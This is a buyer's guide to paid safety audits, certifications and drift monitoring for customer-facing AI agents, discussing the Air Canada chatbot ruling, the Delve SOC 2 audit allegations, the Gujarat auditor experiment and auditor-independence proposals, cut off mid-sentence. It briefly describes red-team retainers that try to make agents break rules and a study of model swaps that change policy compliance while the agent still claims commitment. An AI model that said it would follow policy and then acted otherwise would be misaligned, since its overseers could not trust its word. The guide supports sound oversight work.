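# Paid safety audits and drift monitoring for customer-facing AI agents: what a buyer can verify

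## The services on sale and the parties to a sale

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses with people and can act through tools, for example by looking up an order or refunding a customer. A company that puts an agent in front of its customers is the agent's deployer. Accounting firms, certification bodies and start-ups now offer to test agents, certify them, or monitor them for drift, which is a change over time in how a deployed agent behaves, whatever the cause.

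Sellers generally call these services assurance, which strictly means an independent party's evidence-based conclusion about a stated claim. Some sellers avoid the word. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes accounting software, says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that her company prefers "evaluation report" because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term. A buyer therefore can't reliably tell from a report's name what work was done.

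Two kinds of company use paid audits and monitoring. A commissioning buyer pays to have its own agent audited or monitored. A relying buyer receives an audit that an agent's vendor paid for and has to decide how much to trust it.

### What a customer-facing agent consists of

The language model at the centre usually comes from another company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, almost all of which run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The deployer, or a software platform it rents, then adds four things to the model. Instructions are standing text that the model receives before each conversation. Retrieved documents are passages that software fetches to match the customer's question, such as a paragraph of the returns policy. Tools connect the agent to other systems so that it can act. Filters, often called guardrails in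 the trade, block or alter some of the input and output.

An invented retailer has a refund agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. Software fetches the order record and the returns policy. The model processes these with its instructions and the customer's message, then produces either a reply or a request to the refund tool. A filter screens a reply before the customer sees it, and the payment system sends the money for a refund request. An error can start in any of these parts. An outdated policy page will produce a wrong deadline even if the model works perfectly, and if the refund tool has no upper limit, one misread sentence can lead to a large payment. If the agent fails in one conversation in a thousand, it fails 100 times a month.

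Often no single company can see every part of an agent. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that business customers use to build their own agents, so that the finished agent is a joint product. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers cannot inspect the model. The researchers warn that buyers may take "false assurance" from documents about the model alone, since the behaviour that matters for safety also depends on tools, memory and policies. For example, even a thorough safety report from the model maker does not cover whether the retailer's agent will refund a kettle bought 40 days ago.

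### Why companies pay for outside evidence

Legal liability is one reason, and the best-known case concerns a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

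The damages were small, and the ruling carries little weight as precedent because the tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today points out, its ruling is not a court decision. The reasoning is still useful to a deployer because it depended on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Dated test results would give a company some evidence of that care, though the ruling does not mention testing or suggest that an audit would move responsibility off the deployer. Small awards can also add up, since 100 failures a month at Moffatt's damages would cost about C$65,000. Most retail refunds are smaller than an air fare, but the refund agent can pay out money as well as give information, while the airline's chatbot could only give information.

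Vendors that sell agents to other businesses have a more immediate reason to pay for an audit, because their customers ask for evidence. *AI Accuracy*, from the US accounting firm Sensiba, promotes the firm's AI reports as "audit-ready" evidence for procurement teams and a way to shorten sales cycles. Sensiba is selling those reports, and a German survey of more than 500 companies suggests that demand is patchier. *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*, by the TÜV-Verband and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (2026), reports that only 42 percent vetted their AI suppliers. Among companies already using AI, 52 percent tested applications before use and 40 percent logged or monitored them. The TÜV-Verband represents testing organisations, so it has no obvious motive to overstate these figures, but it does have a motive to publicise the shortfall.

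Insurance is the third pressure, and its effect is harder to judge. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that the Insurance Services Office published in January 2026. The office drafts standard policy wording in the US and is unrelated to the international standards body ISO. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. The two narrower ones remove parts of the same cover. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

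These forms matter less for the refund agent, since a wrongly refused refund causes no injury or property damage. The retailer's likely loss is financial, and it would look to professional liability or cyber policies, where insurers are diverging on AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from any use of AI. Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), but often with a low cap. For example, a programme with a $5 million limit might cap AI claims at $500,000. Cyber policies are also worded for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not cover an agent that pays out wrongly using its own valid credentials.

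Insurers that do sell AI policies often run simulations first to see how likely errors are. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, calls this a de facto audit. It is less certain whether a third party's audit report would lower the retailer's premium. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* advises companies to strengthen their AI governance before renewal to improve their underwriting profile, but does not quantify the benefit.

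### What the buyer receives

Some services examine what an agent does, and others examine how an organisation runs its AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call these outcomes and process. They use "audit" for a check on outcomes and "assurance" for a check on both, which are narrower meanings than the trade usually gives these words. They want both checked because each is an incomplete signal of quality. They acknowledge that their framework does not establish that good process causes good outcomes. They rely on the widely held premise that it helps, and so does a buyer who has only process evidence.

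The simplest purchase is a one-off test report. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells certification as well as writing standards, announced three AI schemes, one of which provides such a report. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval and guardrails in place, and delivers an evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement. The possible measures include answer correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. All the published examples concern text, so a retailer that wants to know whether its agent pays refunds it should refuse would have to ask for that test separately. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* invites enquiries and gives no price.

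A product certificate is a statement that a named system met listed criteria at a given time. BSI offers one through its *AI Risk Management Assessment*, which examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, using the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to show the BSI Mark of Trust. Much of the evidence for this product certificate is therefore about the company's processes. A buyer also needs to check which assessment a mark came from, because BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) offers the same Mark of Trust at the end of a governance module in which the customer takes a short online course and assesses itself, and BSI then verifies the result against eight controls.

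Germany's TÜV testing organisations will sell a joint product certification from 2027. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* lists three certifications that a company can choose separately, which makes it easier to see how thorough each assessment is. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors study documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits the risks of a particular use. Only AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system itself, such as how it copes with unexpected input. In the United States, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells AIUC-1, a certificate specifically for AI agents.

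BSI's remaining scheme covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification, so the retailer has no use for it. BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue regulatory certificates under the Act, and Biometric Update explains that for now the service only helps a customer prepare. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an "AI Act assessment" that has no regulatory force, which could mislead a buyer who relies on it.

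A certificate for a whole organisation is a separate purchase. According to IEC (2023), one of the standard's two publishers, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. In practice, such a system is the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. In the first stage of the audit, according to Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, the auditor reviews documented policies and procedures and looks for gaps. The retailer could hold a valid certificate even if its refund agent misquoted a deadline every day, as long as its routines for finding and fixing such errors met the standard.

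This standard at least has an established check on the certifier. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that BSI was the first certifier to receive accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) is the document business software customers are most used to seeing. It is a report by a certified public accountant who has examined a service company's controls over its systems and data. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked in operation.

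A SOC 2 report can cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company's management chooses the rest, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. Processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, is the category closest to whether refunds are correct. But Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report* lists security, availability and confidentiality as the most common selection for cloud companies. A buyer should check which categories a report includes before relying on it, and even a report that covers all five is not a test of an agent's answers.

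Accountants also sell a more targeted service called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the firm settle on a list of checks, and the firm carries them out and reports the factual results without giving an opinion. Sensiba offers this for AI under a US attestation standard, AT-C Section 215, with checks such as recalculating a model's accuracy on a sample or examining the controls meant to detect drift. The retailer might ask the firm to compare 200 conversations that ended in a refund, one by one, with the returns policy. The firm would report that, say, 7 of the 200 broke the policy, and the reader would decide whether 7 is too many. Such a report may be the most useful document for a commissioning buyer with a definite question, but a relying buyer gets an answer only to the question the vendor chose.

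Finally, a monitoring subscription provides a stream of results instead of a single report. It is also the service with a published price. BeaconShield Labs, a small vendor, charges $5,000 a month for its *AI Safety Retainer Program*, or $50,000 for a year paid in advance. The subscriber gets a monthly round of at least 50 attempts to make the system break its rules, a dashboard with alerts, tests before each new release, a quarterly audit and access to staff by chat. For the refund agent, the monthly price works out to five cents a conversation. The sales page gives an example of accuracy falling from 90 to 70 percent within six months of launch, but no data to support it. One small vendor's list price is weak evidence of what larger firms charge.

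### What each buyer gets to see

A buyer that commissions an audit can give the auditor its logs, ask for more tests of the refund tool, read the failed conversations and have the agent tested again after a repair. Supkis Cheek calls the first stage of such work "scope negotiation". Before the examination starts, the vendor identifies its own risks and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria.

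A relying buyer arrives after that negotiation is over, and what it sees depends partly on formal rules and partly on what the vendor chooses to share. A SOC 2 report is for restricted use, so a vendor may share it with customers, prospects and business partners but not publish it, while a SOC 3 report on the same subjects is open to anyone. A company that commissions a test and does badly has little reason to circulate the result, so the reports that reach relying buyers are probably more favourable than average. Some of the material is also general. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a web page from a maker of customer-service software, describes the standard and what certification demonstrates about an organisation, but a retailer can't learn from it how often a given agent gets a refund wrong. Even a detailed scorecard may be the vendor's own assessment. techUK (2025) describes an AI risk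 assessment with 51 controls, from the security-standards organisation HITRUST, that a company can complete either by itself or with an outside assessor.

One company can be both kinds of buyer. The retailer is a relying buyer when it rents an agent platform and reads the platform's certificates. It becomes a commissioning buyer when it pays for a test of the refund agent it has built on that platform. That test may be the only way to learn how the parts behave together.

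A relying buyer would find many gaps in the public safety information on agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, including eight items on safety, evaluation and impact for each. They found nothing for 135 of these 240 items. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own system card, which is a developer's published account of a system's safety tests. Staufer told Biometric Update (*Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*) that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it.

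Business platforms, the group a retailer would most likely build on, were worse than average, with 66 percent of the safety items missing, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. Compliance documents were much easier to find. The researchers found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, for 25 of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for example, holds compliance certifications and had an outside firm, PacketLabs, try to break into Breeze, but it has not published the method or the results.

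These numbers measure disclosure, as the researchers acknowledge. They read public documents and wrote to the developers but ran no tests of their own, and they note that they may have missed internal evaluations. They also left out agents made for a single field, so a retailer's refund agent would not have qualified for the Index, although several platforms for building one did. A blank entry may mean that a vendor never tested its agent, or that it did and kept the results private, so the relying buyer has to ask the vendor which is true.

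## Choosing an auditor: who pays, and who checks the auditor

A buyer may not be able to tell from an audit report whether the audit was any good. A report without failures may mean that the agent is safe, or that the test was too weak to find anything. Suppose the refund agent breaks the returns policy in one conversation in a hundred, or 1,000 times a month. An auditor who tries 50 typical conversations has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures. With 500 conversations, the chance is below 1 percent. Both auditors could truthfully write "no failures found", and the one who tried only 50 conversations could charge much less.

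### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) shows how such a market can fail, using used cars as the example. In one version, put here into dollars, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car would sell if buyers could see its quality, but only the owner knows it. At a price of $1,000, owners keep the cars that are worth more than that to them. The cars still for sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car, even though every sale would have benefited both sides.

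A market for audits can fail in a similar way. Say a careful audit of the refund agent costs an audit firm $30,000 and a quick one costs $8,000. Buyers would pay $50,000 for the careful audit and $10,000 for the quick one if they could tell them apart. They can't, so they pay what an audit is worth on average. If half the firms are careful, that is $30,000, and the careful firms just cover their costs. If only a third are careful, it is about $23,000, and the careful firms lose money on each audit. They then have to switch to quick audits or leave the market, and the price drops towards $10,000.

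A vendor that pays for an audit because it needs a report to close a sale may prefer a quick audit to a careful one, since the quick one is cheaper, arrives sooner and is less likely to contain bad news. A buyer who relies on the report would prefer the careful audit but isn't the auditor's customer.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), describes goods whose quality stays hidden even after use, unlike a used car, whose faults appear once the buyer drives it. Economists now call these credence goods. Darby and Karni's example is the removal of an appendix. The operation is worth having only if the appendix was diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way and depends on the surgeon for both the diagnosis and the treatment. Darby and Karni thought that repeat custom and second opinions would limit fraud without eliminating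 it, because checking costs money.

An audit is close to a credence good, something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. The retailer will learn something about the audit's quality if customers later complain about failures the auditor said were absent. Without complaints, the retailer still doesn't know whether the audit was careful, and rare failures may take months to show up. A buyer that relies on the audit knows even less, because it sees only the finished report.

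### The Delve case

A 2026 dispute over SOC 2 reports showed how little a reader can learn from such a report. SOC 2 reports do not test an agent's answers, but they resemble most AI audits in that the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

Delve sells software that helps companies gather the evidence for SOC 2 and similar schemes. Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 a former client, under the pseudonym DeepDelver, analyzed the leaked files in *Delve* (2026) and alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that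 audit firms signed them without doing the work.

In a normal SOC 2 engagement, the client describes its system and controls. An independent accountant then designs the tests, runs them and writes the conclusions. According to DeepDelver, the leaked drafts already contained the accountant's part, including the final verdict, while the client's description of its company was still blank. One draft, apparently made to test the software, had keyboard gibberish in place of the client's name.

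The best-known figure in the case is that 493 of 494 draft SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sentence comes from the description of the client's system, which clients often write from a template, and reports can share a sentence without being identical.

The test results are stronger evidence. The leak included 259 drafts of Type 2 reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period. DeepDelver found the same four controls marked as impossible to test in every draft, because the event that would trigger the control had supposedly never happened. According to the drafts, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the period. The fourth control was about holding cyber insurance, but the finding under it was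 about cyber incidents. The finding on security incidents was also missing the same word in all 259 drafts.

If each of the 259 companies had a 99 percent chance of avoiding a security incident during the period, all of them would do so about 7 percent of the time, which is unlikely but possible. Keeping every customer is much less common. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of doing that, the chance that all 259 would is about two in a million. This rough calculation assumes the companies' results are independent, but no plausible correction would make the customer result ordinary.

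The two audit firms named most often in the allegations are Accorp, which handled SOC 2 reports, and Gradient, which handled certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients in the previous six months used one of them, and alleges that both operated from India with little more than a postal address in the United States. Their location matters less than whether they did the tests, and prices are a better clue to how much testing was possible. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. When DeepDelver later approached Gradient directly, a contact there offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 40 hours of work across the two audits.

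Delve denied the allegations. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as a software platform that gives auditors access to evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, and that customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. Delve says repeated text is to be expected because many clients adopt the same set of controls, based on published standards.

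That explains why many reports would list the same controls, but not why 259 different companies would have the same test results. The better defence is that these were drafts, which an auditor could have changed before signing. DeepDelver anticipated this and compared drafts with the final reports that some clients had published. It reports that the text was identical apart from the signature. The comparison covers only a few named companies, so it can't show what happened to all 494 drafts.

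Delve's second statement was more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, offer free repeat audits and stop any automation that touched audit work. He also called the episode a cyberattack, saying someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied its internal data. This may be true, but it concerns how the files got out. Kaushik also described the theft of Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet, which in effect confirmed that the spreadsheet was real, though he maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

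The commercial consequences came quickly. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", The Tech reports. Three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. The legal consequences are much less clear, because no court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the allegations by early December 2026. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* connects Delve to a class action over a data breach at Mercor, which it says relied on Delve. But the page also advertises a Delve competitor, and a breach at an audited company does not prove that its audit was false.

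IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports may also be liable if the certifications turn out to be flawed. At least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in filings with the US securities regulator, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

The same publication attributes the underlying risk to selling compliance mainly on speed and cost. Some accountants agree. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, from Boulay, an accounting firm that sells SOC 2 audits, advises that a software platform should not choose a client's auditor, and that a trustworthy firm does not draft its conclusions in advance. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform has a strong reason not to annoy it. Boulay has an interest in warning customers away from cheaper competitors, but both points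 follow from what an audit is supposed to be.

Customers helped sustain the demand for quick reports. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and let wrong answers go out on security questionnaires. Many of the large companies it sold to recorded that it had a report but never looked at it. Others asked for the underlying evidence, such as the penetration test, and found the problem months before the leak. The company lost several deals because it couldn't produce that evidence.

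### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best evidence on whether payment affects audit results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

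Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

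Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), while repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants covered by the new rules, which makes it hard to blame the old results on incompetence or poor equipment. Those plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

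The experiment tested the changes together, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It also had two advantages that an audit of an AI agent lacks. Emissions have a true value that a second team can measure with the same instrument, and the regulator had legal power over plants that broke the limit. An agent's measured failure rate depends much more on which conversations the auditor tries and what counts as a failure, so two honest auditors could get different answers.

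A single retailer can still copy part of the design. It can agree to pay the auditor a fixed fee whatever the result, and set aside some of the budget for a second firm to repeat a random sample of the tests. Most of the benefit of these repeat tests may come from telling the first firm about them in advance. If the main audit costs $30,000, repeating a tenth of the conversations might cost about $3,000, plus the second firm's time to learn the system. The retailer can't assign auditors at random, because that requires someone with authority over many clients and auditors.

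### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried making audits of AI systems compulsory without changing who pays. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group, and the law sets no minimum for it. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

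The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But they allow the usual arrangement, in which the employer or vendor picks the auditor and pays its fee.

Few audits reached the public. Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and the law's definition leaves employers a lot of room to decide that their software doesn't count. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt, is ignoring the law, or had an audit done and stopped using the tool because it disliked the results.

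City enforcement missed potential violations, according to the New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

It is hard to tell whether the audits published in New York were accurate, because nobody has repeated them on a large scale as the researchers did in Gujarat. But New York's experience shows that a legal duty to be audited is weak when the company decides whether the duty applies to it and the authority rarely checks.

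### Whether competition among auditors can work

Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of competing auditors will favour speed and low cost over safety. He is criticising a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. Under the proposal, a government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check AI developers against them. Developers who volunteered for the checks would get some protection from lawsuits.

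Scholl compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Any agency that refused would lose business at once, while the penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm. The agencies also had government recognition, so a licence did not solve the problem.

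He also doubts that buyers of AI will insist on quality. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own property could burn, but some buyers of AI would be content with a minimal audit because part of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. For the refund agent, the retailer's incentive depends on the type of error. If the agent grants refunds it should have refused, the retailer bears the cost and has a strong reason to want an auditor to find those errors. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, customers bear most of the cost, and the retailer may be less eager to pay for a thorough search.

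Defenders of private auditing usually argue first that an audit firm will protect its reputation, because it expects to sell many audits and one scandal could cost it more than it would gain by pleasing a single client. Scholl accepts that a scandal can ruin an auditor, since clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But he notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that an accountant for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

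Delve's customers also left quickly after a leak of hundreds of reports allowed someone to compare them side by side. A buyer relying on a single report could not have seen the repetition across reports. It could have noticed that the finding under cyber insurance had nothing to do with insurance, but only by reading the test results line by line. Reputation therefore works better if many people read reports closely or someone collects them in one place, but confidentiality makes collecting them difficult.

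Peer review checks auditors without relying on a leak. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) says accounting firms in its peer review programme must have another firm review their accounting and auditing practice every three years. The programme covers work under the institute's attestation standards, including SOC 2. Pearlman explains in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled even though nobody has reviewed its work. A start-up that tests AI agents and isn't an accounting firm may have no comparable review.

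Official oversight is stricter where it exists. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines firms that audit companies listed in the United States and certain brokers and dealers. In July 2025 it announced a settlement with Michael Coglianese, CPA P.C., over failures in the internal quality review of 17 engagements (PCAOB, 2025). The firm agreed to pay $50,000 and improve its quality control. That is less than $3,000 an engagement, which gives some support to Scholl's complaint about weak penalties, though the public order probably hurt the firm more than the fine did. No body with similar powers oversees audits of customer-facing agents.

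Accreditation is a further check on the firms that issue certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, but a buyer has to look it up rather than take the seller's word. According to Inc., the allegations against Delve included certifications by unaccredited overseas firms, while Delve said the firms in its network were accredited. Anyone can settle such a disagreement by searching the accreditation body's register for the certifier's name and the exact standard. However, accreditation for one standard does not cover the other tests the same firm sells.

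### Who else could pay

Scholl's objection is mainly about incentives, so the strongest reply would be to change them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss how to do this for the companies that build the most capable AI models, not for retailers' agents. Some of them work for organisations that test or certify AI, which would benefit from more auditing. They still share Scholl's concern and warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may slide into "rubber stamping", with or without conscious bias.

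The researchers describe another pressure, unrelated to the fee. Evaluators need access to a developer's future models, so they may hesitate to publish anything that could keep them from being invited back. A volunteer could feel this as much as a paid auditor. An outside tester who relies on an agent vendor for a test account is in a similar position.

Brundage and colleagues list several arrangements to replace "auditee pays":

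- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. This would suit the refund agent only if an insurer covered its likely losses, and many policies exclude or cap them. An insurer that also earns money from certificates would have mixed motives, a question that arises with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and its AIUC-1 certificate.
- A regulator could collect money in a pool and pay the auditors from it, much as in Gujarat.
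- An industry body could charge its members a levy and hire the auditors. The researchers think that even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than happens now.
- Business customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors could pay. If 200 retailers on the same agent platform each contributed $500, they would have $100,000 to audit it, and the auditor would work for the companies that rely on the result. A retailer that contributed nothing might still benefit, which makes such a pool hard to start.

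The researchers do not recommend any one of these, because evidence on how well they work is limited. Scholl objects to random assignment because auditors who get their clients by lot no longer have to compete, and competition was supposed to make them develop better tests. This matters more for AI agents than for chimneys, where the method of measurement is settled. The second year in Gujarat suggests that paying auditors more for accuracy could partly solve this problem, but someone would first have to establish the accurate result, which is difficult for an AI agent.

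Other safeguards let the client keep paying the auditor but limit the client's influence over the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Scholl's example of the rating agencies suggests that this body's success would depend on whether it used that power against audit firms the industry relies on.

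The same paper suggests four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. The scale doesn't officially cover audits of refund agents, but a buyer can still ask which statements the auditor checked and which it accepted from the vendor.

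### Questions to ask an auditor

A buyer commissioning an audit can ask the audit firm these questions before signing, while a buyer relying on a vendor's audit can send them to the vendor and ask for the auditor's answers in writing.

1. Who chose you, who pays you, and does any part of the fee depend on the result? A fixed fee, due even if the agent fails, is the easiest safeguard to obtain.
2. How much of your income comes from this client, or from the platform that referred it? A firm that gets most of its work through one platform can't easily afford to lose it.
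3. What else do you sell to this client? The US securities regulator expects auditors under its rules to be independent "in fact and appearance", as the SEC's *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* puts it. An auditor who helped to design the refund agent's safeguards would be grading its own work.
4. Who designed the tests, and who wrote the conclusions? The auditor should be able to show test records with dates earlier than the first draft of its findings.
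5. How many of your clients failed at first, and how many engagements ended without a report? Delve's staff reassured DeepDelver that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. A perfect record may mean that the clients are excellent, but it is also what a very easy test would produce.
6. Did another auditor examine this agent before you, and may we see that report? The vendor has to answer this one, since a new auditor may not know about a predecessor whom the vendor dropped.
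7. Which facts did you check yourself, and which did you accept from the client? For the refund agent, an auditor might have read the payment system's own records or only a summary that the vendor prepared.
8. Who last reviewed your work, when, and with what result? "We are enrolled in peer review" is not an answer. The buyer needs the date of the last completed review, or the name of the accreditation body and the standard it covers.
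9. Do your findings make sense for this particular company? Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests being curious about reports of zero incidents across dozens of organisations. The auditor should be able to explain any control it could not test by pointing to something specific about the client.
10. Will you keep the evidence and let another firm repeat a sample of the tests? An auditor may have good reasons to protect customers' data or keep some test questions secret, but it can usually offer supervised access. If it refuses any form of re-check, the buyer has only the auditor's word for the result.

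## Fixing which system the audit covers

An auditor can only report on the system it tested, and the retailer or one of its suppliers could change any part of the refund agent the day after the test. The buyer and the auditor therefore need to agree on a scope before work starts. The scope is a written description of the exact system, versions, tools, data and uses that the results will cover.

### Why a result doesn't carry over to a different system

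The most obvious change is a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same role description, rules and memories of past decisions, and ran 5,760 tests of whether they followed company policy. In each test, they first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision to make and pushed back on its choice. All three models firmly committed to the policy when first asked, but their decisions differed. Some model swaps changed the compliance rate by more than the normal variation between runs, while others made no measurable difference. The decisions were multiple-choice answers, not real tool calls, so the effect on a live agent could be larger or smaller. Still, asking a new model whether it will follow the returns policy won't tell the retailer whether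 it will.

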